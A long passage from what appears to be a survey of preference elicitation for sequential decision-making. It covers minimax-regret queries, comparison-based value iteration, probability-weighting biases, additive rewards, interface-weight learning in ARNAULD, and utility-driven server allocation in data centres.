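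The second experiment used the toy data centre with its 900 state-action pairs. Regret fell almost to zero after about 200 questions. The questions covered 106.5 different pairs on average, or 12 per cent, while those of the maximin version with the same query rule covered 68 per cent. Regan and Boutilier used their shortcut here, so the near-zero figure is an estimate of the guaranteed loss, not a strict limit. Few people would answer 200 questions, but in a data centre software would answer them, and fewer questions would mean less computing.

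The guarantee is also pessimistic. In Wang and Boutilier's bidding task, the actual loss dropped below 0.1 after about five questions, long before the guarantee did. Hines (2011) notes in *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty* that minimax regret sometimes overestimates the actual loss by up to a factor of ten. A program that waits for a tight guarantee may therefore keep asking questions well after it has found a good policy.

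### Faster calculations between questions

A carer will not wait minutes for each new question, so the calculation has to be quick. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) sped it up by preparing the adversary's options in advance. These options are the nondominated policies, each of which is the best policy for at least one reward function in R. The adversary needs no others, because it always compares the program's policy with the best one for some reward function. In the example, the adversary needs only two policies, always waiting and always prompting.

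A list of nondominated policies reduces the hard subproblem to a series of small linear programs. For each policy on the list, the computer finds the reward function in R that gives that policy the greatest advantage over the program's current policy. On small random MDPs, this took roughly a tenth as long as the original method.

Regan and Boutilier's algorithm starts the list with the best policy for an arbitrary reward function. It then changes one action in one state of a listed policy and searches for a reward function under which the changed policy would beat every policy on the list. If it finds one, it computes the best policy for that reward function and adds it to the list. The list is complete when no such change to any listed policy yields another such reward function.

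The list's length depends much more on the number of unknown reward values than on the size of the task. With two unknown values, going from 4 to 64 states raised the average length from about 3 policies to 11. With 64 states, the list grew rapidly as the number of unknown values increased.

| Unknown reward values | Nondominated policies (average) | Time to find them (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
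| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

An incomplete list works almost as well. If the best policy on a partial list is always within ε of the true best, the program's chosen policy has a maximum regret within 2ε of the minimum. In tasks with 256 states and six unknown values, a list of 500 policies brought the error in minimax regret below 2 per cent. The computer took less than two hours to find these policies, which it could do before interacting with the user. It then calculated regret in under 0.4 seconds.

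The user's answers also shorten the list, since a policy that was best for some reward function may not be best for any that are still consistent with the answers. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (2011), Regan and Boutilier delete such policies and add new ones while the user is thinking, which they assume takes ten seconds. They tested this on a simulated version of the COACH prompting task with 14 steps and 12 unknown reward values. With a fixed list, the guaranteed loss stopped falling after roughly 40 questions, at about 18 per cent of its initial level. With the updated list, it fell to 20 per cent after only about 12 questions, and the program found the optimal policy after about 60.

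This is the most encouraging result for assistive devices, because a carer could realistically answer twelve yes-or-no questions. Sixty is less realistic, and the last 48 remove only a fifth of the original worst-case loss. However, the carer in this test was again a program, and it made no errors when answering questions about abstract rewards, such as the reward for a short delay.

### Comparing sequences of rewards

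In *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards* (2013), Weng and Zanuttini ask the user for comparisons instead of bounds. They assume that the user can rank the possible rewards from worst to best, r₁ < r₂ < … < r_k, but cannot put numbers on them.

Ordinary value iteration, a standard way to solve an MDP, keeps an estimate of every state's value. It improves each estimate by choosing the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state, and repeats this until the estimates stop changing. Interactive value iteration has no numerical rewards to add up, so it counts how many of each reward an action leads to. For example, one action might lead to one r₁ and one r₃, and another to two r₂s.

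Sometimes the ranking alone decides which is better. For example, r₂ and r₃ together must be better than r₁ and r₃. When neither the ranking nor earlier answers decide, the program asks the user. It might ask whether r₁ and r₃ together are at least as good as two r₂s. If the worst reward is 0 and the best of the three is 1, a "yes" means that r₂ is at most 0.5. The question gives the same information as a bound query without mentioning a number or a gamble. Weng and Zanuttini proved that the number of questions grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

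The original version asks a question as soon as it finds two options it cannot rank. *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* (Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues, 2015) makes three changes. Its program first collects all the options for every state, because a third option may beat both of those it would have asked about. It then starts with the question that should rule out the most reward functions, whatever the answer. In early rounds it also ignores small differences, since later answers may settle them. The table gives the average number of questions over 20 simulated runs, with each improvement added to the previous ones.

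| Version | Data centre (90 states, 10 actions) | COACH (14 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 189 | 170 |
| Collecting options before asking | 109 | 115 |
| Asking the most useful question first | 87 | 78 |
| Ignoring small early differences | 66 | 71 |

These tasks resemble the ones that Regan and Boutilier used, but the counts are not directly comparable, because interactive value iteration gets the ranking of the rewards without asking for it and the researchers generated the details of the tasks separately. The regret method also suits an impatient user better, because it can stop after any question with a known limit on the loss, which interactive value iteration does not calculate.

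Gilbert and colleagues think comparisons are much less demanding than stating rewards, and that bound queries may be hard to answer. This is plausible for short sequences such as one r₁ and one r₃. But the counts are expected totals with later rewards discounted, so a real question might be whether 2.3 finished washes and 4.1 prompts are better than 1.9 finished washes and 0.6 prompts. A simulated user can answer that easily, but a carer might find it harder than a standard gamble.

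### Policies for rewards that remain uncertain

Prompting 60 per cent of the time minimises the maximum regret in the example, at 2.4, but a device that decides at random whether to help would be hard to explain to a carer. Without randomising, its best option is to prompt every time, which has a maximum regret of 4. Randomising can also be optimal under criteria other than regret. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* includes an example with uncertain rewards in which the best worst-case policy randomises with a probability of one half. It also shows that when uncertain rewards in different states depend on each other, the best policy can depend on where the task begins.

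Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, suggest preparing several policies that do not randomise and picking one once the uncertainty is resolved. One of their examples is treatment protocols, which may each need clinical approval, so preparing one for every possible kind of patient would be impractical. Their algorithm decides which possible models should share a policy and finds the policy for each group. Adding a second policy consistently reduced regret more than adding any later one, often to nearly zero. In the waiting and prompting example, the two policies would be to always wait and to always prompt, and the regret would be zero. This suggests that a carer setting up an assistive device might only have to choose between a few tested settings. However, the method assumes that someone identifies the true model before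 the device starts work, so someone still has to find out what the user wants.

*Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) deals with uncertainty that persists. For each state, its method recommends a set of actions rather than a single one. The sets are as large as possible while keeping the loss from any combination of choices within a fixed limit. If waiting is worth 4 and prompting is worth between 3 and 5, either choice loses at most 1, so with a limit of 1 the device could leave this decision to the carer. The carer then keeps some discretion and has no questions to answer. Computing the guarantee is difficult, though, because even checking whether some combination exceeds the limit is NP-hard.

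### Mistaken answers and distorted gambles

The guarantees assume that R always contains the true reward function. One mistaken answer can remove it, and the method never puts it back. Suppose prompting is worth 6 but the carer mistakenly says it is worth less than 5. The program then prompts 20 per cent of the time and calculates a maximum loss of 0.8, but the actual loss is 1.6. No later question will reveal the mistake, because the program never again asks about values above 5.

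More questions mean more chances for such a mistake. If one answer in 20 is wrong, the chance of answering 12 questions without a mistake is 54 per cent, and the chance for 60 questions is below 5 per cent. Not every mistake changes the policy, but the risk is a good reason to stop early. Regan and Boutilier can handle an answer of "I'm not sure" by assuming that the reward is close to the value in the question, but they left wrong answers to future work.

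Even a careful respondent can mislead the program if the question is a standard gamble, since people often do not judge gambles by expected utility. According to cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman developed to describe how people actually choose, people replace each probability p with a weight w(p). A common formula for the weight is

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c),

where c measures how much a person distorts probabilities and c = 1 means not at all. With c = 0.61, Tversky and Kahneman's estimate, a 90 per cent chance has a weight of only about 0.71.

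This changes what the answers mean. Suppose an outcome has a utility of 0.75, on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. The program offers a choice between this outcome for certain and a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 10 per cent chance of the worst. The person values the gamble at only 0.71, so they take the sure outcome. The program concludes that the sure outcome's utility is more than 0.9, which rules out the true value of 0.75.

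Hines and Larson (2010), in *Preference Elicitation for Risky Prospects*, simulated people who answer this way. The program questioned them until it could guarantee a loss of at most 0.01. The actual loss exceeded this bound in 31.5 per cent of the runs, and by more than 0.15 in 4 per cent. These rates are probably not typical, because Hines and Larson deliberately chose a decision with probabilities near 0 and 1, where the two theories differ most.

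Hines later examined a wider range of simple two-option decisions. For 44 per cent of them, he found some combination of utilities and realistic probability weights that broke the guarantee, by up to 0.215 for people within one standard deviation of the average. This percentage counts the decisions where a failure is possible, so it doesn't measure how often failures happen. Distortion also varies between people. It seems to be weaker in those who know a situation well, so a professional carer might give more reliable answers than a relative who is new to the task.

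Hines still accepts expected utility as the right standard for choosing on someone's behalf, and treats probability weighting as a distortion to remove from the answers. He and Larson therefore replace the standard gamble with comparisons between two gambles, designed so that the distortion cancels out. They use a first set of questions to find the probability p* for which w(p*) is half of w(1 − p*). For someone who does not distort probabilities, p* is one third.

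The second set of questions measures utilities. Take two outcomes with known utilities, such as $0 at 0 and $80 at 1. The respondent names an amount v that makes these two gambles equally attractive:

- a chance p* of $80, and otherwise nothing
- a chance 1 − p* of v, and otherwise nothing

Under prospect theory, w(p*) × 1 = w(1 − p*) × u(v), and since the first weight is half the second, u(v) must be 0.5. If the respondent names $25, then $30 has a utility of more than 0.5. Further questions of this kind divide the scale more finely. In simulations of people who distort probabilities, the actual loss was typically around 0.01 by the fifth of these questions. When the simulated people followed expected utility, the questions also reduced regret faster than standard gambles did.

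The repair makes more work for the respondent. Finding p* took another 14 questions on average, and the respondent must answer each utility question with an amount instead of a yes or no. Hines suggests splitting each utility question into several yes-or-no questions, which would be easier to answer but take longer. People have managed similar tasks in decision-making experiments, but Hines and Larson tested their method only in simulations.

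A bigger obstacle for assistive devices is that the method needs a continuous scale of outcomes, including an outcome twice as good as the best the decision can produce. This is reasonable for money, but nobody can say what would be twice as good as clean hands. For such outcomes, it makes more sense to avoid gambles where possible. The question about 4 in the example needs no gamble, because the carer can say whether prompting is better than waiting. Interactive value iteration uses only comparisons without gambles, although it assumes that two half-finished washes are exactly twice as good as one.

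## Splitting a reward into parts that can be asked about separately

In the simulated handwashing task where a dozen answers removed most of the worst-case loss, there were 3,012 pairs of states and actions but only 12 unknown reward values. Regan and Boutilier kept the number small by assuming that the reward is a sum:

r = r_goal + r_progress + r_delay + r_prompt.

The four terms reward finishing the task and reaching a new step, and penalise delay and each kind of prompt. Once a carer has said how bad a strong prompt is at the soap step, the program can use the same figure at the towel step. The program found the best policy after about 60 questions. Regan and Boutilier's toy data centre, which had a separate reward for each of 900 pairs, took about 200 questions to reach almost zero regret. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the prompting task was larger and needed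 far fewer questions.

### Local scores and weights

An additive reward gives each feature of a situation a local score u, from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best. It then multiplies each score by a weight λ and adds the results:

r(x₁, …, xₙ) = λ₁u₁(x₁) + … + λₙuₙ(xₙ).

The weights add up to 1 and put the local scores on one scale. Boutilier's *CSC2534 Lecture3* has an example about choosing a car.

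| Feature | Weight | Local scores |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.2 | red 1, blue 0.7, grey 0 |
| Body | 0.3 | two-door 1, four-door 0.8, hatchback 0.2, estate 0 |
| Horsepower | 0.5 | 350: 1, 280: 0.7, 150: 0 |

A red two-door car with 280 horsepower scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85.

The reduction in numbers to find grows quickly with the number of features. Three features with five levels each have 125 joint outcomes. If the best and worst outcomes fix the ends of the scale, a designer who assumes no structure still has to find 123 numbers. An additive reward needs only 11, made up of three intermediate scores for each feature and two weights, which determine the third weight. With ten such features, there are almost 10 million outcomes, but an additive reward needs only 39 numbers.

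A weight measures the difference in value between the best and worst levels of a feature, so it depends on which levels are possible. If the weakest car on sale had 280 horsepower instead of 150, moving from the weakest to the strongest would add 0.15 on the old scale instead of 0.5. A respondent who hears only "How important is power?" cannot know which difference to judge.

If a task can end, the designer also has to decide which moments should get a reward of zero, because adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy. Asking the user whether a given moment is better or worse than having the activity over can help with this decision.

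### Local and global questions

A local question varies one feature and holds the others fixed. For example, a carer might choose between a moderate prompt for certain and an even chance of no prompt or the strongest one, with the same handwashing progress in every case. If the carer prefers the moderate prompt, that prompt's local score is above 0.5. Because progress is fixed, the carer need not guess whether a stronger prompt would get the hands washed, which removes one reason for confusing reward with long-term value.

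Global questions set the weights. Suppose a carer chooses between a sure option with no delay but the worst level of every other feature, and a gamble that gives the best of everything with probability p and the worst of everything otherwise. The sure option is worth λ_delay, the weight of delay, and the gamble is worth p, so λ_delay is the p at which the carer is indifferent between them. These questions use only the extreme levels, but a carer may struggle to imagine strange combinations such as a wash with no delay, the strongest prompts and no progress.

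The distortion of probabilities that Hines studied can affect answers to both kinds of gamble. With an additive reward, a system can avoid gambles by using one feature to measure another. Suppose a carer would accept up to ten seconds of extra delay to replace the strongest prompt with a moderate one. Starting from the same delay, the carer would also accept up to ten seconds more to replace the moderate prompt with none. The two improvements are worth the same, so the moderate prompt has a local score of 0.5.

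Answers of all these kinds fit into the calculation of minimax regret. At first sight there is a difficulty, since the reward multiplies two unknowns, a weight and a local score. The program can treat each product as a single unknown, R(level) = λu(level). A local score of at least 0.5 for a moderate prompt then means

R(moderate) ≥ 0.5 × R(none),

which is a linear constraint, so the same linear programs still work. The value of a policy also becomes simpler. It is the sum over all levels of all features,

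V = Σ F(level) R(level),

where F(level) is the discounted number of times that the policy leads to that level. Two policies that produce each delay and each kind of prompt equally often have the same value under every additive reward, even if one gives its strong prompts after long delays and the other gives them at once.

In *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes* (2011), Regan and Boutilier developed rules for choosing questions about additive rewards, along with exact and approximate algorithms for finding robust policies while the reward is still uncertain. They evaluated the rules and algorithms in autonomic computing and assistive technology.

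The structure helps these domains in different ways. In a research proposal, Regan counts the data centre's lack of a human user as a drawback of using it as a test case, because it doesn't matter there whether people find a question easy. The amount of computing matters instead. For COACH, a human expert has to answer, so the form of the question matters too. Regan proposes asking about how often each level of a single feature occurs. For example, a carer could choose either a wash with two strong prompts and one mild prompt or a wash with five mild prompts, all else being equal. Choosing the first implies that a strong prompt is at most twice as bad as a mild one.

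### When the parts do not add up

The sum is valid only under a condition that designers can test. According to Boutilier, an additive utility function exists exactly when the person is indifferent between any two lotteries that both give the same probability to each level of each feature, regardless of how the levels are combined.

Prompting someone who may be distressed can violate this condition. Suppose a prompt is harmless when the person is calm and upsetting when the person is distressed:

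| | No prompt | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0 | 0 |
| Distressed | −5 | −15 |

One lottery gives equal chances of a prompt while calm and no prompt while distressed, for an expected reward of −2.5. Another gives equal chances of no prompt while calm and a prompt while distressed, for an expected reward of −7.5. Both carry a 50 per cent chance of a prompt and a 50 per cent chance of distress, but anyone with these rewards would prefer the first. A designer could offer a carer this choice before relying on a sum of separate rewards for prompts and distress.

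An additive reward must give a prompt the same penalty in both rows. The least-squares fit to the table is a penalty of 5, which is too high for calm people and too low for distressed ones. If a prompt has an expected benefit of 7, a device using this penalty will prompt everyone, although prompting a distressed person does more harm than good. If the expected benefit is 3, the device will prompt nobody, although a calm person would gain from a prompt. Asking more questions about the penalty won't fix this, because no single value is right for both groups.

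The eight-week trial of COACH showed a similar interaction, this time between prompts and whether people needed them. The additive reward in Regan and Boutilier's simulated version of the task cannot represent this interaction, because the penalty for a prompt is the same whether or not the person was about to act anyway. Testing with a simulated carer whose true rewards are additive cannot reveal the interaction either.

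The usual repair is to score the features that interact as a group and add up the group scores, which decision analysts call generalised additive utility. If prompts and distress each have five levels, scoring them jointly means scoring 25 combinations instead of 10 levels, which is still far fewer than scoring every complete situation. It takes less work to keep the original sum and add one new feature, such as "prompt while distressed", with its own weight, but the designer has to suspect the interaction in order to add it.

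### Learning the weights of an interface

Few people can say in numbers how annoying a drop-down list is, but most can choose between a list and a slider when they see both. Gajos and Weld (2005), in *Preference Elicitation for Interface Optimization*, built ARNAULD, a program that learns from such choices. They did not believe that users could coherently judge gambles over the properties of an interface, and they thought asking users to price outcomes in dollars was too abstract.

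ARNAULD finds the weights for another program, SUPPLE, which generates user interfaces automatically. SUPPLE takes a description of what the user needs to control, a list of the controls a device can display and a record of typical use. It then searches for the layout with the lowest cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed:

cost = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_K f_K.

Each factor f describes a property of the layout. Some factors are 1 if a property, such as the use of a slider, is present and 0 if it is not. Others measure an amount, such as the number of lines by which a list is too short. SUPPLE has more than 40 factors, and its developers had set the weights by hand and had to repeat the work whenever they added a new kind of control.

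Some of ARNAULD's information comes from ordinary use. A user can right-click on the volume control of a stereo and replace a drop-down list with a slider. The program treats this as a preference, so the list must cost at least as much as the slider. If the slider is horizontal, the inequality is

w(list) + w(list for a number) ≥ w(slider) + w(horizontal slider).

The weight for "list for a number" is an example of the repair described above, because it lets the reward function score a list as a poor way to set a volume but a good way to pick a country.

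ARNAULD also has users choose between pairs. It first shows two versions of a single control in isolation, such as a slider and a list. Sliders take up more room, so using many of them may require SUPPLE to divide the interface into tabs. When a choice would change the rest of the layout, ARNAULD shows both complete interfaces and has the user choose again. Users can therefore indicate that they prefer sliders to lists, but would rather have lists than an interface divided into tabs.

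Customisations are harder to interpret than answers. Someone who replaces the sliders with lists may dislike sliders or may only want to get rid of the tabs. ARNAULD assumes that the user prefers the new control in general, because Gajos and Weld expected most customisations to reflect general preferences. When the change affects the rest of the interface, the program also asks the user whether the result is better overall.

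To find the weights, ARNAULD looks at the cost of each rejected option minus the cost of the chosen one. Call this difference dᵢ for choice i. The program searches for weights that make

m − α Σ ξᵢ

as large as possible, while every choice satisfies dᵢ ≥ m − ξᵢ. Here m is the margin by which the chosen options should win. The slack ξᵢ, which is never negative, lets choice i fall short of the margin, and α sets the price of doing so. If a user contradicts an earlier answer, no weights fit both, but the program can pay for some slack and carry on. In the minimax-regret method, by contrast, one wrong answer can rule out the true reward for good. ARNAULD gives up something in exchange, since it cannot guarantee a limit on the loss.

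Gajos and Weld added a term that keeps the weights close to their default values until the user has made enough choices to justify changing them. The whole calculation took at most 0.2 seconds with 40 weights. A method based on random sampling reached essentially the same weights but needed about 40 seconds to do so accurately.

### Choosing pairs and testing the result

ARNAULD's better rule for choosing questions starts from the layout that is best under the current weights and compares each control with the alternatives for the same job. If an alternative would score better on its own, SUPPLE must have rejected it to benefit the rest of the layout. ARNAULD asks about the alternative with the largest such advantage or, if none has one, about the closest alternative. As with the current-solution rule for minimax regret, the questions concern options that could plausibly change the decision.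 Gajos and Weld compared this rule with one meant to halve the range of possible weights.

In a test with simulated users, the researchers drew the questions from two interfaces, a classroom controller and a search page, and evaluated the learned weights on three others. With either rule, about 25 questions, fewer than the number of weights, were enough for the learned weights to produce layouts almost as good as those from the true weights. This is possible because many different sets of weights produce the same layout.

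The researchers then reversed each answer with 10 per cent probability. The layout-based rule still needed only about 25 questions. The halving rule did noticeably worse because it spread its questions evenly over the weights and was slow to return to those that a wrong answer had distorted.

Gajos and Weld also ran an informal user study with four experienced programmers, two of whom had worked on SUPPLE. All four produced a cost function they found satisfactory in 10 to 15 minutes. The two SUPPLE developers had first set the weights by hand, which took 20 to 40 minutes. Their choices in ARNAULD contradicted those weights in 26 and 22 per cent of cases. In a further 12 and 9 per cent, only the choice or only the weights showed a preference.

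This rate of disagreement is high for people who knew the program well, and it gives some reason to distrust rewards that designers set by hand. It does not show that the learned weights were better. All four participants thought them more accurate, but nobody compared the resulting interfaces without knowing which weights had produced them. The participants were also far from typical users, and some had trouble spotting all the differences between two complex layouts. A person with poor sight or a memory impairment would probably find this harder.

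ARNAULD can learn only reward functions that are sums. Gajos and Weld discuss RIA, a system that chooses what information to show in reply to a query. RIA multiplies many of its parameters together, so ARNAULD could learn one group of them only while the others stayed fixed.

### What people choose and how well they perform

SUPPLE's original cost function estimated the effort of operating each control, whereas ARNAULD infers its cost function from what people choose. People may choose a layout that is harder for them to operate. For example, someone with a tremor might choose a compact layout because it looks tidy and then keep missing its small buttons. With a cost function learned from that choice, the system would continue to produce small buttons.

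Whether this is a mistake depends on why the person chose the compact layout. If they expected it to be faster, a measurement of speed should replace that expectation. If they know it is slower and like it anyway, a designer who switches to large buttons is replacing the user's goal with another.

With an additive reward, the device can measure the time and errors for each layout, and the user is asked only about the trade-offs between speed, accuracy and appearance. For example, a task might take 50 seconds with four errors on the compact layout, and 40 seconds with one error on the large one. If the user considers an error as bad as a five-second delay, these results are equivalent to 70 and 45 seconds without errors. The compact layout is then the right choice only if the user would accept more than 25 extra seconds per task for its appearance. Tiredness or pain would need separate terms,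 since timing the task or showing the user pictures of the layouts wouldn't reveal them.

### Features that users define themselves

All of this assumes that designers know which features matter. Users may think in terms that are missing from the model, such as a "comfortable" route for a powered wheelchair, and two users may mean different things by the same term. Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani developed a method for learning a user's definition of such a term together with the weight they give it (*Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility*, 2010). Their example is a "safe" car, which a parent may define by its child restraints and a fast driver by its brakes.

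They write the utility of an option x as

u(x) = r(x) + b c(x),

where r is an additive reward for the ordinary features. The term c(x) is 1 if the option meets the user's definition and 0 if it does not, and b is the bonus for meeting it. Both b and c are unknown at the start. The researchers assume that the definition is a list of requirements, all of which an option must satisfy.

The program can learn what the user means by "comfortable" by asking whether they would call a particular route comfortable. If the user says yes to a smooth, quiet and level route, the definition cannot require anything that this route lacks. If the user also says yes to a route that is smooth and level but busy, quiet is not a requirement. If the user says no, the route fails at least one requirement, but the program cannot tell which from that answer alone.

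Learning the full definition of a term such as "comfort" before asking about anything else can waste questions. Suppose route A is short, smooth and busy, with an ordinary reward of 6, and route B is long, smooth and quiet, with a reward of 1. A comfortable route earns a bonus between 0 and 8, and comfort may require smoothness, quiet or both. The program recommends A, which is worse than B by at most 3, when comfort requires quiet and the bonus is 8. Now the program asks whether A is comfortable. If the user says yes, both routes earn the bonus, so A is better and the program can stop without learning the bonus's size. If the user says no, comfort must require quiet, and asking the user to choose between the routes shows whether the bonus exceeds 5. The program doesn't need to learn whether comfort also requires smoothness, because both routes are smooth.

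With two routes, the device could have asked the user to choose one. Knowing something about how the reward is defined becomes useful when there are thousands of options, because one answer can affect many of them.

Comparisons are ambiguous while the definition is uncertain. If a user prefers B to A, the ordinary features may be responsible, or the bonus may be. The program therefore records what the preference would imply in each case:

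- If only B is comfortable, r(B) + b > r(A).
- If only A is comfortable, r(B) > r(A) + b.
- If both or neither are comfortable, r(B) > r(A).

Boutilier and colleagues choose the next question by splitting the current worst-case loss into a part from the ordinary features and a part from the bonus. In the example, these are −5 and 8. If the bonus part is larger, the program asks about the definition. Otherwise, it asks for a comparison.

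They tested the method with simulated users on randomly generated product choices. In the smaller version, products had 20 yes-or-no features in about 2,100 possible combinations, and the definition could involve up to five of the features. Switching between the two kinds of question halved the guaranteed limit on the loss after about 12 questions. The actual loss fell much faster, to roughly 2 per cent of the initial limit after 10 questions, and the program found the best product after about 30 questions on average.

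With definitions drawn from ten features, the guaranteed limit was still about a sixth of its original size after 100 questions. Strategies that used standard methods to learn the definition, without regard to the decision, did significantly worse. Another strategy asked for a comparison of two options and then whether each one met the definition. It took more questions overall, but three questions about the same pair may be less work to answer than three unrelated ones.

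Boutilier and colleagues call for user studies, which could examine several of the model's assumptions. A simulated user has a fixed definition of "comfortable", while a real wheelchair user may discover what the word means to them only by trying a few routes. Comfort may also come in degrees, which the basic model leaves out. The definition must also be expressible in features that the system records, which the researchers acknowledge is not always possible for qualities such as beauty. If a route is uncomfortable because vibration hurts the user's back, a system that records only distance, traffic and slope cannot learn the definition, however many questions it asks.

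## Utility functions for self-managing computer systems

A data centre already records most of what its administrators care about, such as response times, costs and power use. To manage itself, it also needs information about how they would trade one off against another. Administrators can provide this through rules for action, target levels or a utility function over the measurements, though few can write such a function unaided.

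### Rules, goals and utilities

A rule for action specifies what to do in a given situation, such as adding a server whenever the processors are more than 80 per cent busy. Walsh and colleagues object that people who write such rules must know the system's low-level workings, which self-management is supposed to make unnecessary. A rule also does not include the preference behind it. The 80 per cent threshold might reflect impatient customers, expensive servers or a guess, so when servers become cheaper nobody knows whether to change it.

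A goal sets a target, such as a response time below 30 milliseconds, and leaves the system to work out how to meet it. Goals are easier to write, but they only divide outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Once the response time reaches 29 milliseconds, further improvement doesn't count. If two applications cannot both meet their targets, the goals do not determine which should miss. Some designers soften goals by minimising the total shortfall, but then they have to decide how to compare shortfalls in different applications.

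A utility function settles such conflicts by giving every outcome a number on a common scale. As early as 1968, Ivan Sutherland proposed a market in which users would bid for computer time according to their own utility functions. Many later designs also attached utility directly to resources. Walsh and colleagues think this is too hard for administrators, who may know what a fast response is worth to a customer but not what a fourth server is worth.

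### From response times to servers

Their design therefore has two levels. Each application has a manager program with a service-level utility function U(S, D), which scores the service S that users receive when demand is D. The manager also has a performance model, which predicts the service from the number of servers R, the demand and the control settings C, such as how the application routes requests. From these it calculates a utility for servers,

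Û(R) = max over C of U(S(C, R, D′), D′),

where D′ is the forecast demand. Û(R) is the most that the application can earn from R servers if it uses them as well as possible. A central program, the arbiter, receives these figures from every manager and finds the division of servers with the largest total. Managers adjust their settings within seconds, while the arbiter works on a scale of minutes, because a server has to finish its current work and may need new software before it can change hands.

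Suppose, for illustration, that a trading website receives 120 requests a second and that each server can process 100 a second. A standard queueing formula gives an average response time of 1/(100 − 120/R) seconds. The administrator has set the utility of a response time of T milliseconds at

U(T) = 1000/(1 + exp((T − c)/3)),

which falls steeply from nearly 1,000 to nearly 0 around T = c. A batch job, which nobody is waiting for, earns 100 for each server. The table shows the total utility of each way to divide three servers.

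| Servers for trading | Servers for batch job | Trading response time | Total utility, c = 30 | Total utility, c = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 17 ms | 988 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 25 ms | 941 | 1,093 |
| 1 | 2 | Overloaded | 200 | 200 |
| 0 | 3 | No service | 300 | 300 |

With c at 30, the website gets all three servers. If the administrator decides customers will tolerate 40 milliseconds, one server moves to the batch job, and neither the performance model nor the arbiter has to change. If demand rises to 270 requests a second, the response time is 100 milliseconds even with three servers, which has almost no utility. The arbiter then gives all three servers to the batch job.

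Walsh and colleagues saw the same behaviour in their prototype, which ran a simulated trading site and a batch workload on three real servers for 575 seconds. At the first peak in demand, three servers were too few to earn the site any utility, so the arbiter took them all away and returned them when demand fell. Later in the run, the researchers moved the centre of the site's utility curve from about 30 milliseconds to 40. The site's manager then calculated that the site needed fewer servers, and the site kept its servers at the next peak.

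The run shows that the system carries out the utility function it has, and that a reasonable-looking function can have drastic consequences. The curve is flat beyond its steep part, so a delay of a tenth of a second counts the same as a complete outage. An administrator who drew the curve with ordinary days in mind might be dismayed to see the site abandoned at its busiest moment.

The performance model needs expert knowledge, and in the prototype it also needed 15 minutes of measurement for every sampled combination of demand and servers. Tesauro, Das and colleagues, in *Utility-Function-Driven Resource Allocation in Autonomic Systems*, compared a queueing model with reinforcement learning, in which the manager learns from experience the value of each number of servers at each level of demand. The manager kept these values in a table with 650 entries, and the arbiter chose a random allocation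 one time in ten so that the manager would encounter unusual cases. On the prototype, the two methods earned almost the same utility, even counting what reinforcement learning lost by experimenting. Both did much better than the best fixed allocation, whether there were two applications or three.

When the administrator's preferences change, a queueing model remains valid because it predicts response times rather than utility. The learned table, however, contains long-term values under the old utility function, and Tesauro and colleagues expect that the manager might have to relearn it from scratch. Modeling preferences separately from the system's behavior is therefore useful even when learning both together would be simpler.

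IBM also used the design in its products. In *The Utility of Utility*, Kephart (2011) describes two products that had been hard to connect because one worked with the chance of missing a response-time goal and the other with processor cycles per second. The new interface between them used the value of having n servers. Kephart adds that the change was more complicated than it sounds, because the products had different release cycles and IBM had to introduce it gradually.

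### Asking for a few points on each curve

If calculating the utility of one allocation takes a long simulation, a manager cannot recalculate the whole utility curve each time demand changes. In their 2003 work on data centres, Boutilier and colleagues therefore have the arbiter request only a few points on it. Their method relies on monotonicity, the assumption that extra resources never make an application worse off, because it can leave them unused. If an application's utility is 4 with one unit and 10 with three, its utility with two must be between 4 and 10.

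The arbiter then chooses the allocation with the smallest maximum regret, as a program does when a carer's rewards are uncertain. Suppose the arbiter has to divide three units of capacity between servers A and B. Each server earns 0 with no units, while A earns 12 and B earns 9 with all three. Their earnings with one or two units are unknown.

Giving everything to A earns 12 for certain. In the worst case, A could have earned 12 with only two units and B could have earned 9 with the third, for a total of 21, so the maximum regret is 9. Giving A two units and B one has a maximum regret of 12, because both might earn nothing when giving everything to A would have earned 12. The other two allocations also have a maximum regret of 12, so the arbiter starts by giving everything to A. It then requests one value at a time.

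| Latest answer | Best allocation (A, B) | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 0 | 9 |
| A earns 10 with two units | 3, 0 | 7 |
| B earns 6 with one unit | 2, 1 | 3 |
| A earns 5 with one unit | 2, 1 | 0 |

After the second answer, giving two units to A and one to B is certain to earn 16. The only allocation that might beat it gives one unit to A and two to B, which could earn as much as 10 + 9 = 19. The third answer lowers that limit to 5 + 9 = 14, so the current allocation is optimal, and there is no need to calculate what B earns with two units.

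When resources can be divided as finely as one likes, some regret may never disappear. An application's utility might jump from zero to its maximum at one critical amount, and that amount can always fall between two of the points the arbiter samples. Boutilier and colleagues prove that in the worst case no finite number of questions brings the maximum regret below half of the largest utility at stake for any application. Repeatedly halving every interval reaches this limit after at most 2n(n − 1) questions to each of n applications, but many of those questions are about amounts that no sensible allocation would use.

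Their more practical rule uses two allocations, the one the arbiter currently prefers and the alternative that could outperform it by the most. For each application, it takes the intervals containing the application's share under each allocation, selects the one with the greater combined uncertainty in utility and resources, and requests the utility at its midpoint. Boutilier and colleagues tested this on simulated data centres with three and four applications. In the runs they plot, regret fell roughly exponentially with the number of questions, and much faster than with random questions or with halving every interval. They describe these single runs as typical but report no averages, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

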